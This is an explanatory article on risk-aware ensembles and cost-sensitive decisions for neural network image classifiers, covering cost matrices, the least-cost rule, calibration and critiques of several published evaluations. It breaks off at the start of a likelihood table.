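# Risk-aware ensembles of neural network classifiers: construction, metrics and what their evaluation shows

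## Image classifiers, their errors and ensembles

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "lorry" or "stop sign". Developers usually build one by training a neural network on pictures that people have already labelled, and they judge it by its accuracy, the share of new pictures it labels correctly. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, even though some mistakes do more harm than others. *Risk-Aware Neural Network Ensembles*, a doctoral thesis from the University of York (Alpizar Santana, 2022), gives the example of a 30 km/h sign on a residential road. If the classifier misreads the sign as 20 km/h, a car that obeys loses a little time, but if it misreads the sign as 130 km/h, somebody may die.

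A class pair consists of a true class and the wrong class that the classifier predicts. For example, "30 read as 20" is one class pair and "30 read as 130" is another. A risk-aware ensemble combines several networks to make harmful class pairs rarer, with an acceptable loss of overall accuracy.

### From pixels to a label

The network receives an image as numbers, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its computing units, called neurons, stand in layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the layer before it by a set of weights, adds up the products and a constant offset, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum (a popular one just replaces negative sums with zero). The last layer produces one raw score per class. Raw scores can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a final step, the softmax function, turns them into probabilities. For raw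 scores o₁, o₂ and so on, the probability of class i is

pᵢ = exp(oᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(oⱼ)

Suppose the raw scores for a speed sign are 4 for "30", 3 for "20" and 1 for "130". Their exponentials are 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7, which sum to 77.4. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. The label is the class with the largest probability (the arg max), here "30".

The formula does not guarantee that about 70% of the signs to which the network gives 0.705 for "30" really are 30s. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) point out in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* that a network may be accurate but badly calibrated, or the reverse.

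### Why training treats all wrong labels alike

Training begins with random weights. The program runs through the labelled images in small batches, measures how wrong the current probabilities are, works out how that measure would change with each weight, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. One full pass through the images is an epoch, and a network may need dozens or hundreds of them. The measure of wrongness is the loss function, and for classifiers the usual choice is cross-entropy:

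loss = −Σⱼ yⱼ log pⱼ

Here yⱼ is 1 for the true class and 0 for all others. As the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, every term except the true class's is therefore zero, and the loss on an image is minus the logarithm of the network's predicted probability for the true class.

*A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) notes that predictions for the wrong classes do not affect the cross-entropy loss. Suppose two networks classify a 30 speed limit sign, and both give "30" a probability of 0.4. The first gives "20" a probability of 0.5 and "130" a probability of 0.1, and the second swaps these two values. Both have a loss of −ln 0.4, or about 0.92, although the first network's error would slow the car down and the second's would send it through a residential street at 130.

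The softmax makes the class probabilities sum to 1, so probability assigned to a wrong class is unavailable to the true one. The derivative of the loss with respect to the raw score of class j is pⱼ − yⱼ, which for a wrong class is its probability. A training step therefore pushes the score for "130" down harder when the network gives that class a probability of 0.5 than when it gives it 0.1. The push on each wrong class is proportional to its probability and doesn't depend on how much harm that error would cause.

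There is a good reason to weight all errors equally. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues note that cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is best only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. A loss that penalizes some errors more than others may lose this property. Developers who care about harm can keep the loss unchanged and account for harm when they choose the label, using a table that rates the harm of mistaking each class for another, or they can give harmful errors more weight in training.

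### Counting errors

A confusion matrix is a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted one. Alpizar Santana, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Mitigating Risk in Neural Network Classifiers*, a short conference paper on the method that the thesis develops, print a small example with three classes:

| True class | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
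| A | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| B | 3 | 14 | 6 | 23 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 9 | 14 |
| Total | 16 | 20 | 16 | 52 |

The correct predictions lie on the diagonal. There are 35 of them among 52 images, which makes an accuracy of 67.3%.

Precision is the fraction of a class's predictions that are correct, so it measures how far to trust a predicted label. The classifier predicted A 16 times and was right 12 times, which gives a precision of 12/16 = 0.75 for A, compared with 14/20 = 0.70 for B and 9/16 = 0.56 for C. Recall is the fraction of the images truly in a class that the classifier labels correctly. It labelled 12 of the 15 images of A correctly, a recall of 0.80, compared with 14/23 = 0.61 for B and 9/14 = 0.64 for C. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which falls towards the lower value when they are far apart. It is 0.77 for A, 0.65 for B and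 0.60 for C. The "macro" average, which weights each class equally, is 0.675.

None of these figures reflects how dangerous each kind of error is. Suppose that misclassifying B as C is dangerous, while misclassifying B as A is only a nuisance. In the table, the dangerous error happens six times and the nuisance three times. If these two counts were swapped, the dangerous error would be half as frequent, but accuracy would stay at 67.3% and the recall of every class would be unchanged. The precision of A would fall and that of C would rise, and the averaged F1 score would drop slightly, from 0.6751 to 0.6746, even though the classifier would be much safer.

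### Images for training, for choosing and for the final test

A network with enough weights can fit its training images almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones, so its training error is a biased guide to the error that matters, which is its error on all the images it might be given. Nobody can compute that error, but a sample of labelled images not used to build the classifier gives a fair estimate, provided the sample comes from the same source as the images the classifier will be given.

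Developers also make choices after training, such as which architecture to use, how many epochs to train for, which of thirty networks to keep, and how much weight to give each in a combination. Each choice based on a set of images fits the classifier slightly to that set, so developers usually divide their images into three sets. They use training images to set the networks' weights, selection images (called the validation set in most texts) to make the choices, and held-out images only for the final measurement. *Dive into Deep Learning* says that practice is less clear-cut, since real test sets are seldom discarded after one use, and that the book's own scores come from validation data. Keeping the sets separate matters even more for an ensemble than for a single network, because choosing and weighting the members is also a form of fitting.

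Four public collections of images recur in this field:

- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images in ten classes of animals and vehicles, 50,000 of them for training.
- CIFAR-100 spreads the same number of training images over 100 classes.
- The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) consists of images of German road signs, and the York thesis uses a subset of it.
- ImageNet, in its usual form, offers roughly a million training images in 1,000 classes.

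### Several networks instead of one

An ensemble runs several trained networks, its members, on the same image and combines their outputs into one prediction. Three ways of combining matter here, and they can disagree. Imagine three members looking at a 30 sign:

| Member | "20" | "30" | "130" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 30 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 20 |
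| Average | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 30 |

In a plain vote (hard voting), each member contributes only its label, and "20" wins by two to one. Averaging the probabilities (soft voting) lets the confident member outweigh the two less confident ones, and the ensemble answers "30". A weighted average counts some members more than others. Alpizar Santana and colleagues give each member a separate weight for every class, so a network can count for more on the classes it recognises well and less on the others. With ten members and the ten classes of CIFAR-10, that makes 100 weights to choose. The weighted sums no longer need to add up to 1, so they are scores for picking a label and not probabilities as they stand.

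Combining networks helps only if their answers differ. An easy way to make them differ is to change only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order in which training images arrive. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) defines a deep ensemble as a set of networks with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds, whose predictions are averaged. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who proposed the method, also tried giving each member its own random resample of the training data, an older technique called bagging, and found that it made results worse. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct images, and deep networks do better with more data. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) reports from that original work that five members clearly improve on one network and that going beyond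 ten adds little, while the computation required rises in proportion to the number of members.

Training runs that minimise the same loss on the same images can produce different networks because the loss has many low points, and the starting weights determine which one a run reaches. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, trained identical architectures from different starting weights. The networks reached similar accuracy with weights that pointed in unrelated directions, and their predicted labels for individual images differed far more than those of successive snapshots from a single run. When the researchers varied the starting weights and the order of the images separately, both produced differences, but the starting weights produced more. Some later studies find the order of the images more important.

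In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network to a chosen point, copied it, perturbed one copy, and then trained both on exactly the same batches. Changing a single weight early in training reliably led the two copies to different solutions, but the same change later did not. They also found that networks pre-trained on other data were orders of magnitude more stable than those started from random weights. An ensemble whose members all start from one such pre-trained network may therefore get less variety from the randomness of training alone.

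Different networks can make the same mistakes. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. Of these, 60.7% classified one test image correctly, but only 36.2% did so for another. Each member of an ensemble of such networks is therefore more likely than not to misclassify the second image.

The same experiment gives a reason not to choose ensemble members by their test scores. Jordan's networks averaged 94.42% accuracy, and the best seeds exceeded 95%. But when he split the 10,000 test images in half, the quarter of networks that did best on one half beat the average on the other by only 0.02%. Their higher scores came almost entirely from luck with particular images. Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, had found that accuracies around 90.5% and 91.0% on CIFAR-10 were equally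 common across 500 seeds, so a half-point gain in a single run is very weak evidence that a method is better.

This does not hold for every property of a network. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studies certified robustness, roughly the share of images for which a small disturbance provably cannot change the label. Across only ten seeds, its standard deviation was 28.8%, against 0.1% for the ImageNet accuracies that Picard had measured. The networks and data differ, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful. The seeds' scores on two sets of test images had a correlation of 96.3% on one dataset and 45.5% on another, so a seed's advantage partly carried over to new images. Held-out images are needed in each case to check whether a network with few harmful errors on the selection images keeps that advantage.

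### Four meanings of "risk"

Papers on these ensembles use the word "risk" for four different quantities, which an invented example helps to distinguish. A classifier is given 1,000 photographs of speed-limit signs that read "30". It reads 978 correctly, 20 as "20" and two as "130". Each mild misreading, "20", has a penalty of 1, and each dangerous one, "130", has a penalty of 50.

Expected cost is the average harm per image, which here is (20 × 1 + 2 × 50) / 1,000 = 0.12. This is close to the statistical meaning of "risk", the average loss over all the cases that might arise. The result depends heavily on the value of 50, which is a judgement rather than a measurement.

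Engineers who follow risk-management standards often rate the likelihood and impact of an event on a scale from very low to very high, then read a risk level from a table, instead of assigning each error a numerical penalty. The York work follows this approach, guided by the international standard ISO/IEC 31010. In its table, a low likelihood and a very high impact give a low risk level. Each pair of classes is rated separately, so a low rate of mild errors cannot offset a high rate of dangerous ones.

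A third quantity, the conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of cases. Here, the ten images in the worst 1% are the two dangerous misreadings and eight mild ones. Their losses total 108, so the CVaR is 10.8, and the 978 correct readings do not lower it.

Some classifiers can abstain on some images. Coverage is the share of images they answer, and selective risk is the error rate, or the expected cost, among those answers. If the classifier abstains on the 100 signs it is least sure about, and 15 of its 22 errors are among them, coverage is 90% and the error rate among the answers falls from 2.2% to 0.8%. But if both of the "130" readings are among the seven remaining errors, the expected cost per answered image is still 0.117, almost the same as before.

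## The cost of an error and the least-cost decision

A camera on a car takes 1,000 images, and two classifiers, A and B, each label every image "pedestrian" or "background". Suppose a missed pedestrian costs 100 and a false alarm, which makes the car brake for nothing, costs 1. Classifier A misses 10 pedestrians and raises 30 false alarms. Classifier B misses 2 and raises 38. Both make 40 errors, so both are 96% accurate, but A's errors cost 10 × 100 + 30 × 1 = 1,030 and B's cost 2 × 100 + 38 × 1 = 238.

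The 100 and the 1 are entries in a cost matrix, a table that assigns each pair of true and predicted classes a number for the harm done, usually with zeros for correct answers. Multiplying each count in the confusion matrix by its entry, adding the products and dividing by the number of images gives an expected cost of 1.03 for A and 0.238 for B. If the entry for a miss is c instead of 100, A's total is 10c + 30 and B's is 2c + 38, so B has the lower total whenever c is above 1, by a margin that grows with c.

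The entries in a cost matrix must all be measured from the same baseline. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, criticises the matrix that came with a well-known set of German loan applications. It assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a customer who defaults, 1 to rejecting a customer who would have repaid, and 0 to the two correct decisions. Rejecting an applicant leaves the bank's cash unchanged whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so Elkan argues that both rejections must have the same cost. The 1 is forgone profit, which is measured from a different baseline than the 5 lost when a customer defaults.

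Elkan's criticism of the loan matrix as "incoherent" describes a flaw that is less serious than that word suggests. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) shows that adding the same amount to every entry for one true class changes no decision, and the loan matrix differs from a coherent one by exactly such a shift. The shift does change percentage savings, however. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 images contain a pedestrian, and 10 is added to both pedestrian entries to include the cost of braking for a real pedestrian. A's total cost is now 1,230 and B's is 438. The difference is still 792, but B's saving has fallen from 77% to 64%. A reported 77% cut in cost therefore means little without the cost matrix.

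### The least-cost rule

The same matrix can choose the labels in the first place. For a single image, the expected cost of answering k is

R(k) = Σⱼ pⱼ c(j, k)

where pⱼ is the probability that the true class is j, and c(j, k) is the cost of answering k when it is. The least-cost rule works this out for every label and picks the smallest.

For the car, answering "background" has an expected cost of 100p, where p is the probability of a pedestrian, and answering "pedestrian" has an expected cost of 1 − p. "Pedestrian" has the lower expected cost when p is above 1/101, or about 0.0099, so the car should brake even for an object that is probably not a pedestrian. With two classes and zero cost for correct answers, the threshold is always the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two error costs. Elkan gives the example of a bank that rationally refuses a large card payment that is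 most likely legitimate.

With more classes there is no single threshold, but the sum works the same way. Take the speed sign to which the network gave probabilities of 0.705 for "30", 0.260 for "20" and 0.035 for "130", and suppose that these are the costs:

| True sign | Read as 20 | Read as 30 | Read as 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5 | 60 |
| 30 | 1 | 0 | 50 |
| 130 | 10 | 8 | 0 |

Answering "20" has an expected cost of 0.705 × 1 + 0.035 × 10 = 1.06, compared with 1.58 for "30" and 50.9 for "130". The rule selects "20", although "30" is nearly three times as probable, because driving slightly too slowly has a low cost. If the limit is either 30 or 130, the rule selects "130" only when its probability is above 86%.

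### Combine first, then decide

An ensemble can apply the least-cost rule before or after combining its members' outputs, and the order can change the decision. Suppose three members assign "pedestrian" probabilities of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.06. The average is 0.021, which is above the threshold of 1/101, so the ensemble chooses "pedestrian". If each member instead applies the rule to its own probability and the ensemble takes a majority vote, "background" wins two to one. Voting can also fail in the other direction. With probabilities of 0.010, 0.010 and 0, "pedestrian" wins two to one, although the average of 0.0067 is below the threshold.

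Unlike voting, averaging takes into account how far each member was from the threshold. Because R(k) is a weighted sum, averaging the members' expected costs gives the same result as averaging their probabilities and then applying the rule. The average of three probabilities is at least a third of the largest, so a single member that gives "pedestrian" a probability of 3/101 (about 0.03) or more brings a three-member ensemble to or past the threshold for that answer. This helps if the member is responding to something real, but if it is erratic, the car will often brake unnecessarily.

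### What the rule demands of the probabilities

A rule with a threshold near 1% depends on small probabilities being accurate. Suppose a network assigns a pedestrian probability of 0.005 to each of 1,000 images, 20 of which actually show a pedestrian. The rule labels them all "background", at a cost of 2,000, whereas labelling them all "pedestrian" would have cost 980. The network may rank images well and have excellent accuracy, but it is badly calibrated near the threshold. *Class Probability Estimation and Cost-Sensitive Classification Decisions* notes that computed class probabilities have often proved inaccurate.

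An ensemble that averages its members' probabilities is never more confident than its members are on average. It is equally confident if they all favour the same class and less confident otherwise. In the speed-sign ensemble above, the members' highest probabilities were 0.85, 0.50 and 0.50, which average 0.62, while the ensemble's highest was 0.57. An ensemble is also usually more accurate than its members. If the members are overconfident, both the lower confidence and the higher accuracy improve calibration. *Risk-aware Classification via Uncertainty Quantification* (Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) describes overconfidence in wrong answers as usual for deep networks, so averaging often helps.

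If each member is already well calibrated, though, averaging makes calibration worse. For example, if the members have an average confidence of 90% and are right 90% of the time, their ensemble might have an average confidence of 87% and be right 93% of the time. The ensemble then gives too much probability to the other classes, and with a threshold of 1/101, a small excess on "pedestrian" causes many false alarms. It is safer to combine the networks first and then calibrate the result. A common method is temperature scaling, which divides all raw scores by one number, fitted on labelled images that the networks didn't train on. If the ensemble averages probabilities, the logarithms of those averages can serve as the raw scores. Sensoy and colleagues warn that a network calibrated this way can still be wrong on images unlike those used for fitting.

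Checking a tail probability takes many images as well. Among 1,000 images each given a 1% probability of showing a pedestrian, the number of pedestrians would typically differ from the expected ten by about three through chance alone. For cases where the probabilities are unreliable but their ranking is reliable, Ling and Sheng describe trying different thresholds on labelled examples and keeping the one with the lowest total misclassification cost. This is easy with two classes but requires a more elaborate method with ten.

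The least-cost decision also depends on how common each class is in use. Elkan corrects for a change in class frequency by multiplying the network's odds for a class by the odds of that class in use and dividing by its odds in training. This assumes that pedestrians, and likewise backgrounds, look the same as they did in training. Suppose a network trained on half pedestrians and half background gives an image a probability of 0.5, which is odds of 1. On a road where one image in 100 shows a pedestrian, the corrected odds are 1/99, or a probability of 0.01. This is only just above the threshold, so on that road, applying a cutoff of 0.5 to the uncorrected output of a network trained on balanced classes happens to give almost exactly the least-cost decision. Ling and Sheng make the general point that class frequencies and costs are interchangeable, so doubling the share of pedestrians has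 the same effect on the decision as doubling the cost of missing one.

### MetaCost

An early use of ensembles in this field was to supply the probabilities. In 1999 Domingos proposed MetaCost, a procedure that makes any classifier sensitive to costs without changing how it works. As Ling and Sheng describe it, MetaCost first builds a bagged ensemble of decision trees to estimate the class probabilities of every training example. It then relabels each example with the least-cost class and trains one ordinary classifier on the relabelled data. Domingos found that MetaCost almost always led to much lower costs than either a classifier that ignored costs or two methods that changed the class proportions.

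The relabelling deliberately gives many background images the label "pedestrian", so that the final classifier predicts "pedestrian" wherever the ensemble's estimates gave that prediction the lower expected cost. Running the final classifier takes only as much computation as running a single model. According to Waikato's *Metacost*, the manual page of one implementation, the results should resemble those of a bagged ensemble that uses the least-cost rule. If the cost of a miss is later changed to 200, MetaCost requires a new round of relabelling and training, whereas the ensemble requires changing only one number.

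The idea is not straightforward to apply to deep networks, because a network that has fitted its training images almost perfectly gives them probabilities close to 0 or 1, which leaves the rule with nothing to relabel. Bagging partly solves this, because the members whose resamples left an image out can estimate its probabilities, but it tends to make deep ensembles somewhat less accurate. The Waikato implementation instead uses all members to estimate each image's probabilities.

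### Probabilities that come with a strength

A probability of one third for each of three classes can mean that the evidence is plentiful but evenly split, or that there is none. Evidential classifiers distinguish the two cases. Sensoy and colleagues replace the softmax output with a non-negative evidence count for each class and add a prior count of 1 to each. Evidence of 3, 6 and 16 becomes counts of 4, 7 and 17, which give probabilities of 0.14, 0.25 and 0.61. Evidence of 7, 7 and 7 gives the same probabilities as no evidence at all, but a much narrower Dirichlet distribution around them.

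The least-cost rule does not use this extra information. Expected cost depends only on the average probabilities, so both cases get the same label. Sensoy and colleagues instead build the costs into the prior. Their network redistributes the prior counts for each image, with the total fixed at the number of classes, and is trained to do this in a way that lowers the expected cost. When there is little evidence, the prior shifts the answer towards the label that is least costly if wrong, and this effect fades as evidence grows.

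The tests of the method used LeNet, a small, old network. For CIFAR-10, the cost matrix assigns a cost of 1 to confusing one animal class with another or one vehicle class with another, 10 to classifying an animal as a vehicle, and 50 to classifying a vehicle as an animal.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 cost | MNIST accuracy | MNIST cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1% | 11.39 | 99.4% | 9.23 |
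| Ordinary plus a cost penalty | 72.3% | 4.92 | 99.35% | 7.47 |
| Evidential, no costs | 72.8% | 10.37 | 99.3% | 7.91 |
| Evidential, prior trained on costs | 72.4% | 2.58 | 99.32% | 2.92 |

The costs in this table must be averages per mistake. On MNIST (handwritten digits), the highest possible cost of an error is 81 and the ordinary network misclassifies 0.6% of images, so its cost per image can't exceed 0.49. On CIFAR-10, the cost per image falls from about 3.2 to 0.7, a large gain at equal accuracy. A variant given only the cost of the decisions it had taken did nearly as well (2.85 per mistake).

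The accuracy of 72% weakens the result, because it is far below the 94% that Jordan's networks reached on the same images and left many more errors whose cost could be reduced. The result is also weaker because no competing method in the table applied the least-cost rule to an ordinary network's probabilities, although the cost matrix was available. With these costs, the rule gives a vehicle class once the vehicle classes' combined probability passes roughly one sixth.

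The two approaches can also disagree when an error is serious. Suppose missing a pedestrian costs a hundred times as much as braking unnecessarily. If the evidence is 97 for "background" and 3 for "pedestrian", and the whole prior of 2 goes to "pedestrian", the probability of a pedestrian is 5/102, or 0.049. A classifier that picks the most probable class answers "background", but the least-cost rule would brake. Sensoy and colleagues intend their model to pick the most probable class when it is confident, which doesn't minimize expected cost when the costs of the two errors are this unequal.

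### Costs in training

Elkan advised training on the data as they are and using the costs only when making the decision. The alternative is to include the costs in training, most simply by weighting the examples. If every pedestrian image counts 100 times in the loss, a network that would have given a probability of 0.01 gives about 0.50, so choosing the most probable class is already the least-cost decision. But the outputs no longer estimate the true probabilities. Applying the 1/101 threshold to them counts the costs twice and triggers braking at a true probability of about one in 10,000.

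Class weights depend only on the true class, so they give every wrong label for an image the same weight. *Risk-Calibrated Learning* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) proposes a loss for medical images that also depends on which wrong label the network predicts. It sorts the diagnoses into benign and malignant and builds a severity matrix, with 1 for confusing two diagnoses in the same group, 5 for a benign image read as malignant and 20 for a malignant image read as benign. During training, the loss on each image is the usual cross-entropy multiplied by the matrix entry for its true class and the network's current prediction. If the network gives the true class of a malignant image a probability of 0.4, the loss is 0.92 when it predicts another cancer and 18.3 when it predicts a benign growth.

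The multiplier acts only on the preferred label. If the network gives its highest probability, 0.41, to a malignant class and 0.39 to a benign one, the ordinary loss applies, although a small shift in these probabilities would lead to a dangerous error. Despite the method's name, the published evaluation doesn't measure whether the resulting probabilities are calibrated.

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates judge safety by the critical error rate, the share of malignant images that the classifier calls benign. Their main comparison is with focal loss, which gives extra weight to images the network finds hard. They used a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT-B16). Each cell shows focal loss first and the severity loss second:

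| Images | Network | Critical error rate | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | ResNet-50 | 0.00% → 0.00% | 99.5% → 99.3% | 0.995 → 0.993 |
| Brain MRI | ViT-B16 | 0.20% → 0.10% | 99.0% → 98.6% | 0.990 → 0.985 |
| Breast tissue | ResNet-50 | 2.95% → 2.36% | 53.8% → 56.0% | 0.174 → 0.278 |
| Breast tissue | ViT-B16 | 0.89% → 0.59% | 54.8% → 47.8% | 0.259 → 0.101 |
| Prostate tissue | ResNet-50 | 9.07% → 6.23% | 63.6% → 69.3% | 0.561 → 0.599 |
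| Prostate tissue | ViT-B16 | 10.69% → 0.81% | 71.1% → 57.8% | 0.666 → 0.436 |
| Skin lesions | ResNet-50 | 39.41% → 18.24% | 80.9% → 76.1% | 0.692 → 0.595 |
| Skin lesions | ViT-B16 | 43.32% → 24.10% | 76.3% → 69.0% | 0.590 → 0.541 |

The rate falls in every row where it wasn't already zero, and in two of those rows accuracy rises. The headline 92% reduction on prostate tissue comes with a 13-point loss of accuracy. The transformer on breast tissue looks worse still, with a macro F1 of 0.101. A program that gave every image the same one of the eight labels and was right 47.8% of the time would have a macro F1 of 0.08, so the network seems to barely distinguish the classes.

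A classifier that calls everything malignant has a critical error rate of zero, so the rate is informative only alongside the number of false alarms. On the skin lesions, ResNet-50's misses fell from 121 to 56 and its false alarms rose from 176 to 252. Under the loss's own weights of 20, 5 and 1, total cost fell by 27%, about half the 54% fall in misses. The published counts add up to 410 errors before and 417 after, which is hard to reconcile with a 4.8-point loss of accuracy on the same images. The choice of penalties adjusts the balance between misses and false alarms. With penalties of 1 and 20 instead of 5 and 20, the critical error rate fell to 3.58% and the macro F1 to 0.455.

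Changing the decision threshold also adjusts the balance between the two kinds of error, and it takes much less computation. If a false alarm costs 5 and a missed malignancy costs 20, the least-cost rule calls a lesion benign only when the probability of malignancy is below about 0.2. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates didn't test this rule on an ordinary network, so their experiments can't show that the new loss does more than move the threshold.

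Ferzana (2026), in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, did put the two side by side, though on simulated sensor readings and not on images. The task was to predict whether a robot would get into trouble in the next five seconds, with a cost of 1 for straying from its path, 5 for a near miss and 25 for a collision. For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, the results were:

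| Method | Share of severe events caught | False-alarm rate | Cost of missed events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced classes, no costs | 0.851 | 0.143 | 1,940 |
| Moved threshold | 0.918 | 0.237 | 1,044 |
| Training weighted by cost | 0.985 | 0.333 | 313 |
| Weights that also vary with speed, distance and sensor noise | 0.998 | 0.499 | 82 |

Every improvement comes with more false alarms, which the last column does not count. When Ferzana set the last two methods to the same false-alarm rate of about 0.333, they caught 0.984 and 0.986 of the severe events. Almost all of the apparent gain from the varying weights came from a more cautious setting. Nobody ran the same matched test between the moved threshold and the weighted training, which would settle whether costs belong in training. Ferzana also reports a cost-weighted F1 score, in which each detected or missed failure is weighted by one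 plus its cost. This score penalises false alarms, and it peaks at the third method (0.935) and falls to 0.921 at the fourth.

A better classifier helped more than any weighting. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, left missed events worth 24 without cost weights, compared with 313 for the weighted linear model. Training with costs can still be worthwhile when a network has too little capacity to learn everything and should use it for the distinctions where mistakes are dangerous, or when an ensemble needs members with different strengths, as in the York method's specialist networks. But there is little evidence that it beats an ordinary network with a well-chosen threshold.

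### Distance in a class hierarchy

A cost matrix for 1,000 classes has 999,000 entries to fill in, so many researchers derive the costs from a hierarchy of the classes. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) measures the severity of a mistake by the height in the tree of the closest common ancestor of the true and predicted classes. Mistaking one breed of dog for another is mild because the two share an ancestor low in the tree, whereas a dog and a lorry share one only near the top. Bertinetto and colleagues compared well-known ImageNet networks from several years and found that the number of mistakes had dropped dramatically, but the proportions of mild and severe ones had hardly changed.

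They propose two changes to the loss. Hierarchical cross-entropy splits the probability of a class such as husky into steps down the tree (animal, then dog among animals, then husky among dogs) and gives the early steps more weight. Soft labels replace the single correct answer with target probabilities that decay exponentially with distance from the correct class in the tree. With three classes and a decay rate of 4, the targets are 0.87 for the correct class, 0.12 for a class halfway up the tree from it and 0.02 for one at the full distance.

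Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, found a flaw in how the field scored such methods. Average severity per mistake divides by the number of mistakes, so a classifier can improve its score by making more mild ones. If a classifier makes 100 mistakes of severity 8 and then adds 100 of severity 2, the average falls from 8 to 5, even though no image is classified better than before and 100 are classified worse. Karthik and colleagues observed largely this pattern on two large datasets when they tuned the two hierarchical losses to score well. The networks still made the severe mistakes and made additional mild ones. Averaging over all images, with zero for the correct ones, fixes the flaw and gives the expected cost. The hierarchical losses also left the networks badly calibrated.

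As an alternative, Karthik and colleagues apply the least-cost rule to an ordinary network, with tree distances as costs. This considerably improved the ranking of the most probable classes, with very little loss of accuracy. But they prove that the rule never changes the top label when that label's probability is above 0.5. Suppose class i has such a probability. Switching the prediction to class j increases the cost by the full distance between i and j if the truth is i, and reduces it by at most that distance otherwise. The first case is more likely, so switching raises the expected cost.

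The proof works for any costs that behave like distances, meaning that confusing two classes costs the same in both directions and never more than the sum of the costs of going through a third class. The costs of a missed pedestrian and a false alarm differ, and such differences are why the car can brake at a probability of 0.021 and the speed sign could change from "30" to "20" at 0.705. Tree distances cannot produce such decisions. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates object to the hierarchical losses on the same ground, because a tree assigns the same distance to calling a cancer benign as to calling a benign growth cancer. A tree that put all speed limits under one heading would also treat reading 30 as 20 and reading 30 as 130 as equally severe.

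Hierarchies have a more natural use inside an ensemble. Bertinetto and colleagues describe designs in which a generalist network assigns the image to a broad group and expert networks then tell the group's members apart. A simple version needs only two networks. Suppose the first gives "lamppost" 0.40, "car" 0.35 and "bus" 0.25. The second, trained only on broad groups, gives "vehicle" 0.8 and "street furniture" 0.2. Multiplying each class's probability by its group's and rescaling gives 0.50 for "car", 0.36 for "bus" and 0.14 for "lamppost". This corrects the first network's top choice, which was in the wrong group. However, the first network had already put 0.60 on vehicles, so the product partly counts the same evidence twice and needs recalibration before anyone applies costs to it.

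Later work still uses distances between classes as a stand-in for the cost of an error, but derives them from other sources. *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge* (2022) uses the similarity in meaning between the correct and predicted classes as an acknowledged substitute for penalties set by people. Its method includes this similarity in training on deliberately disturbed images, and led to milder mistakes than standard training under several kinds of image degradation, such as blur or changed brightness. People still have to judge whether mistakes that are milder in meaning are also safer in a given application.

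### Who sets the costs

Ling and Sheng note that research usually takes the cost matrix as given and that domain experts can supply it. In practice, researchers often supply it themselves. Ferzana calls the ratio of 1 to 5 to 25 a reasonable engineering judgement and checks that a milder one, 1 to 2 to 5, still raises the share of severe events caught to 0.960. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates recommend that clinicians or engineers set the penalty for a missed cancer by how deadly the disease is, then adjust the other penalty until the false alarms are tolerable, so the second penalty is in effect a limit on the clinic's workload.

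A single number for each class pair also ignores how the cost of the same error varies with circumstances. In Elkan's card example, the cost of approving a fraudulent payment is the amount of that payment, which differs from case to case. Missing a pedestrian ten metres away at speed is more dangerous than missing one forty metres away at walking pace, but a classifier given only the image may have no measure of speed or distance.

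The decisions are less sensitive to the assumed costs than the total cost is. Halving the cost of a missed pedestrian from 100 to 50 moves the threshold from 0.0099 to 0.0196, and only images with predicted probabilities between those two values get a different label. Developers can also calculate the cost ratio at which a change becomes worthwhile. On skin lesions, the severity loss produced 65 fewer misses and 76 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if a missed cancer is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm, and few people would dispute that it is. Other trade-offs are harder to judge. For example, needless braking affects a car's passengers while misses harm people on the road, so the two groups may want very different ratios. Some engineers avoid stating a ratio and instead rate likelihood and impact in words.

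## Risk levels and residual risk

The expected harm from an error is the product of three numbers: how often the true class occurs, how often the classifier mislabels it as a particular wrong class, and how much harm that does. The York method rates each factor on a five-step scale (very low, low, medium, high, very high) and combines the ratings with two look-up tables instead of multiplying. Experts on the application rate how often each class will occur and how harmful each type of misclassification would be. They also set the error-rate thresholds between steps and the highest risk level they will accept. Only the error rates come from testing the networks.

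### From three ratings to one level

The likelihood table combines how often a class occurs (rows) with how often the networks make the error (columns):

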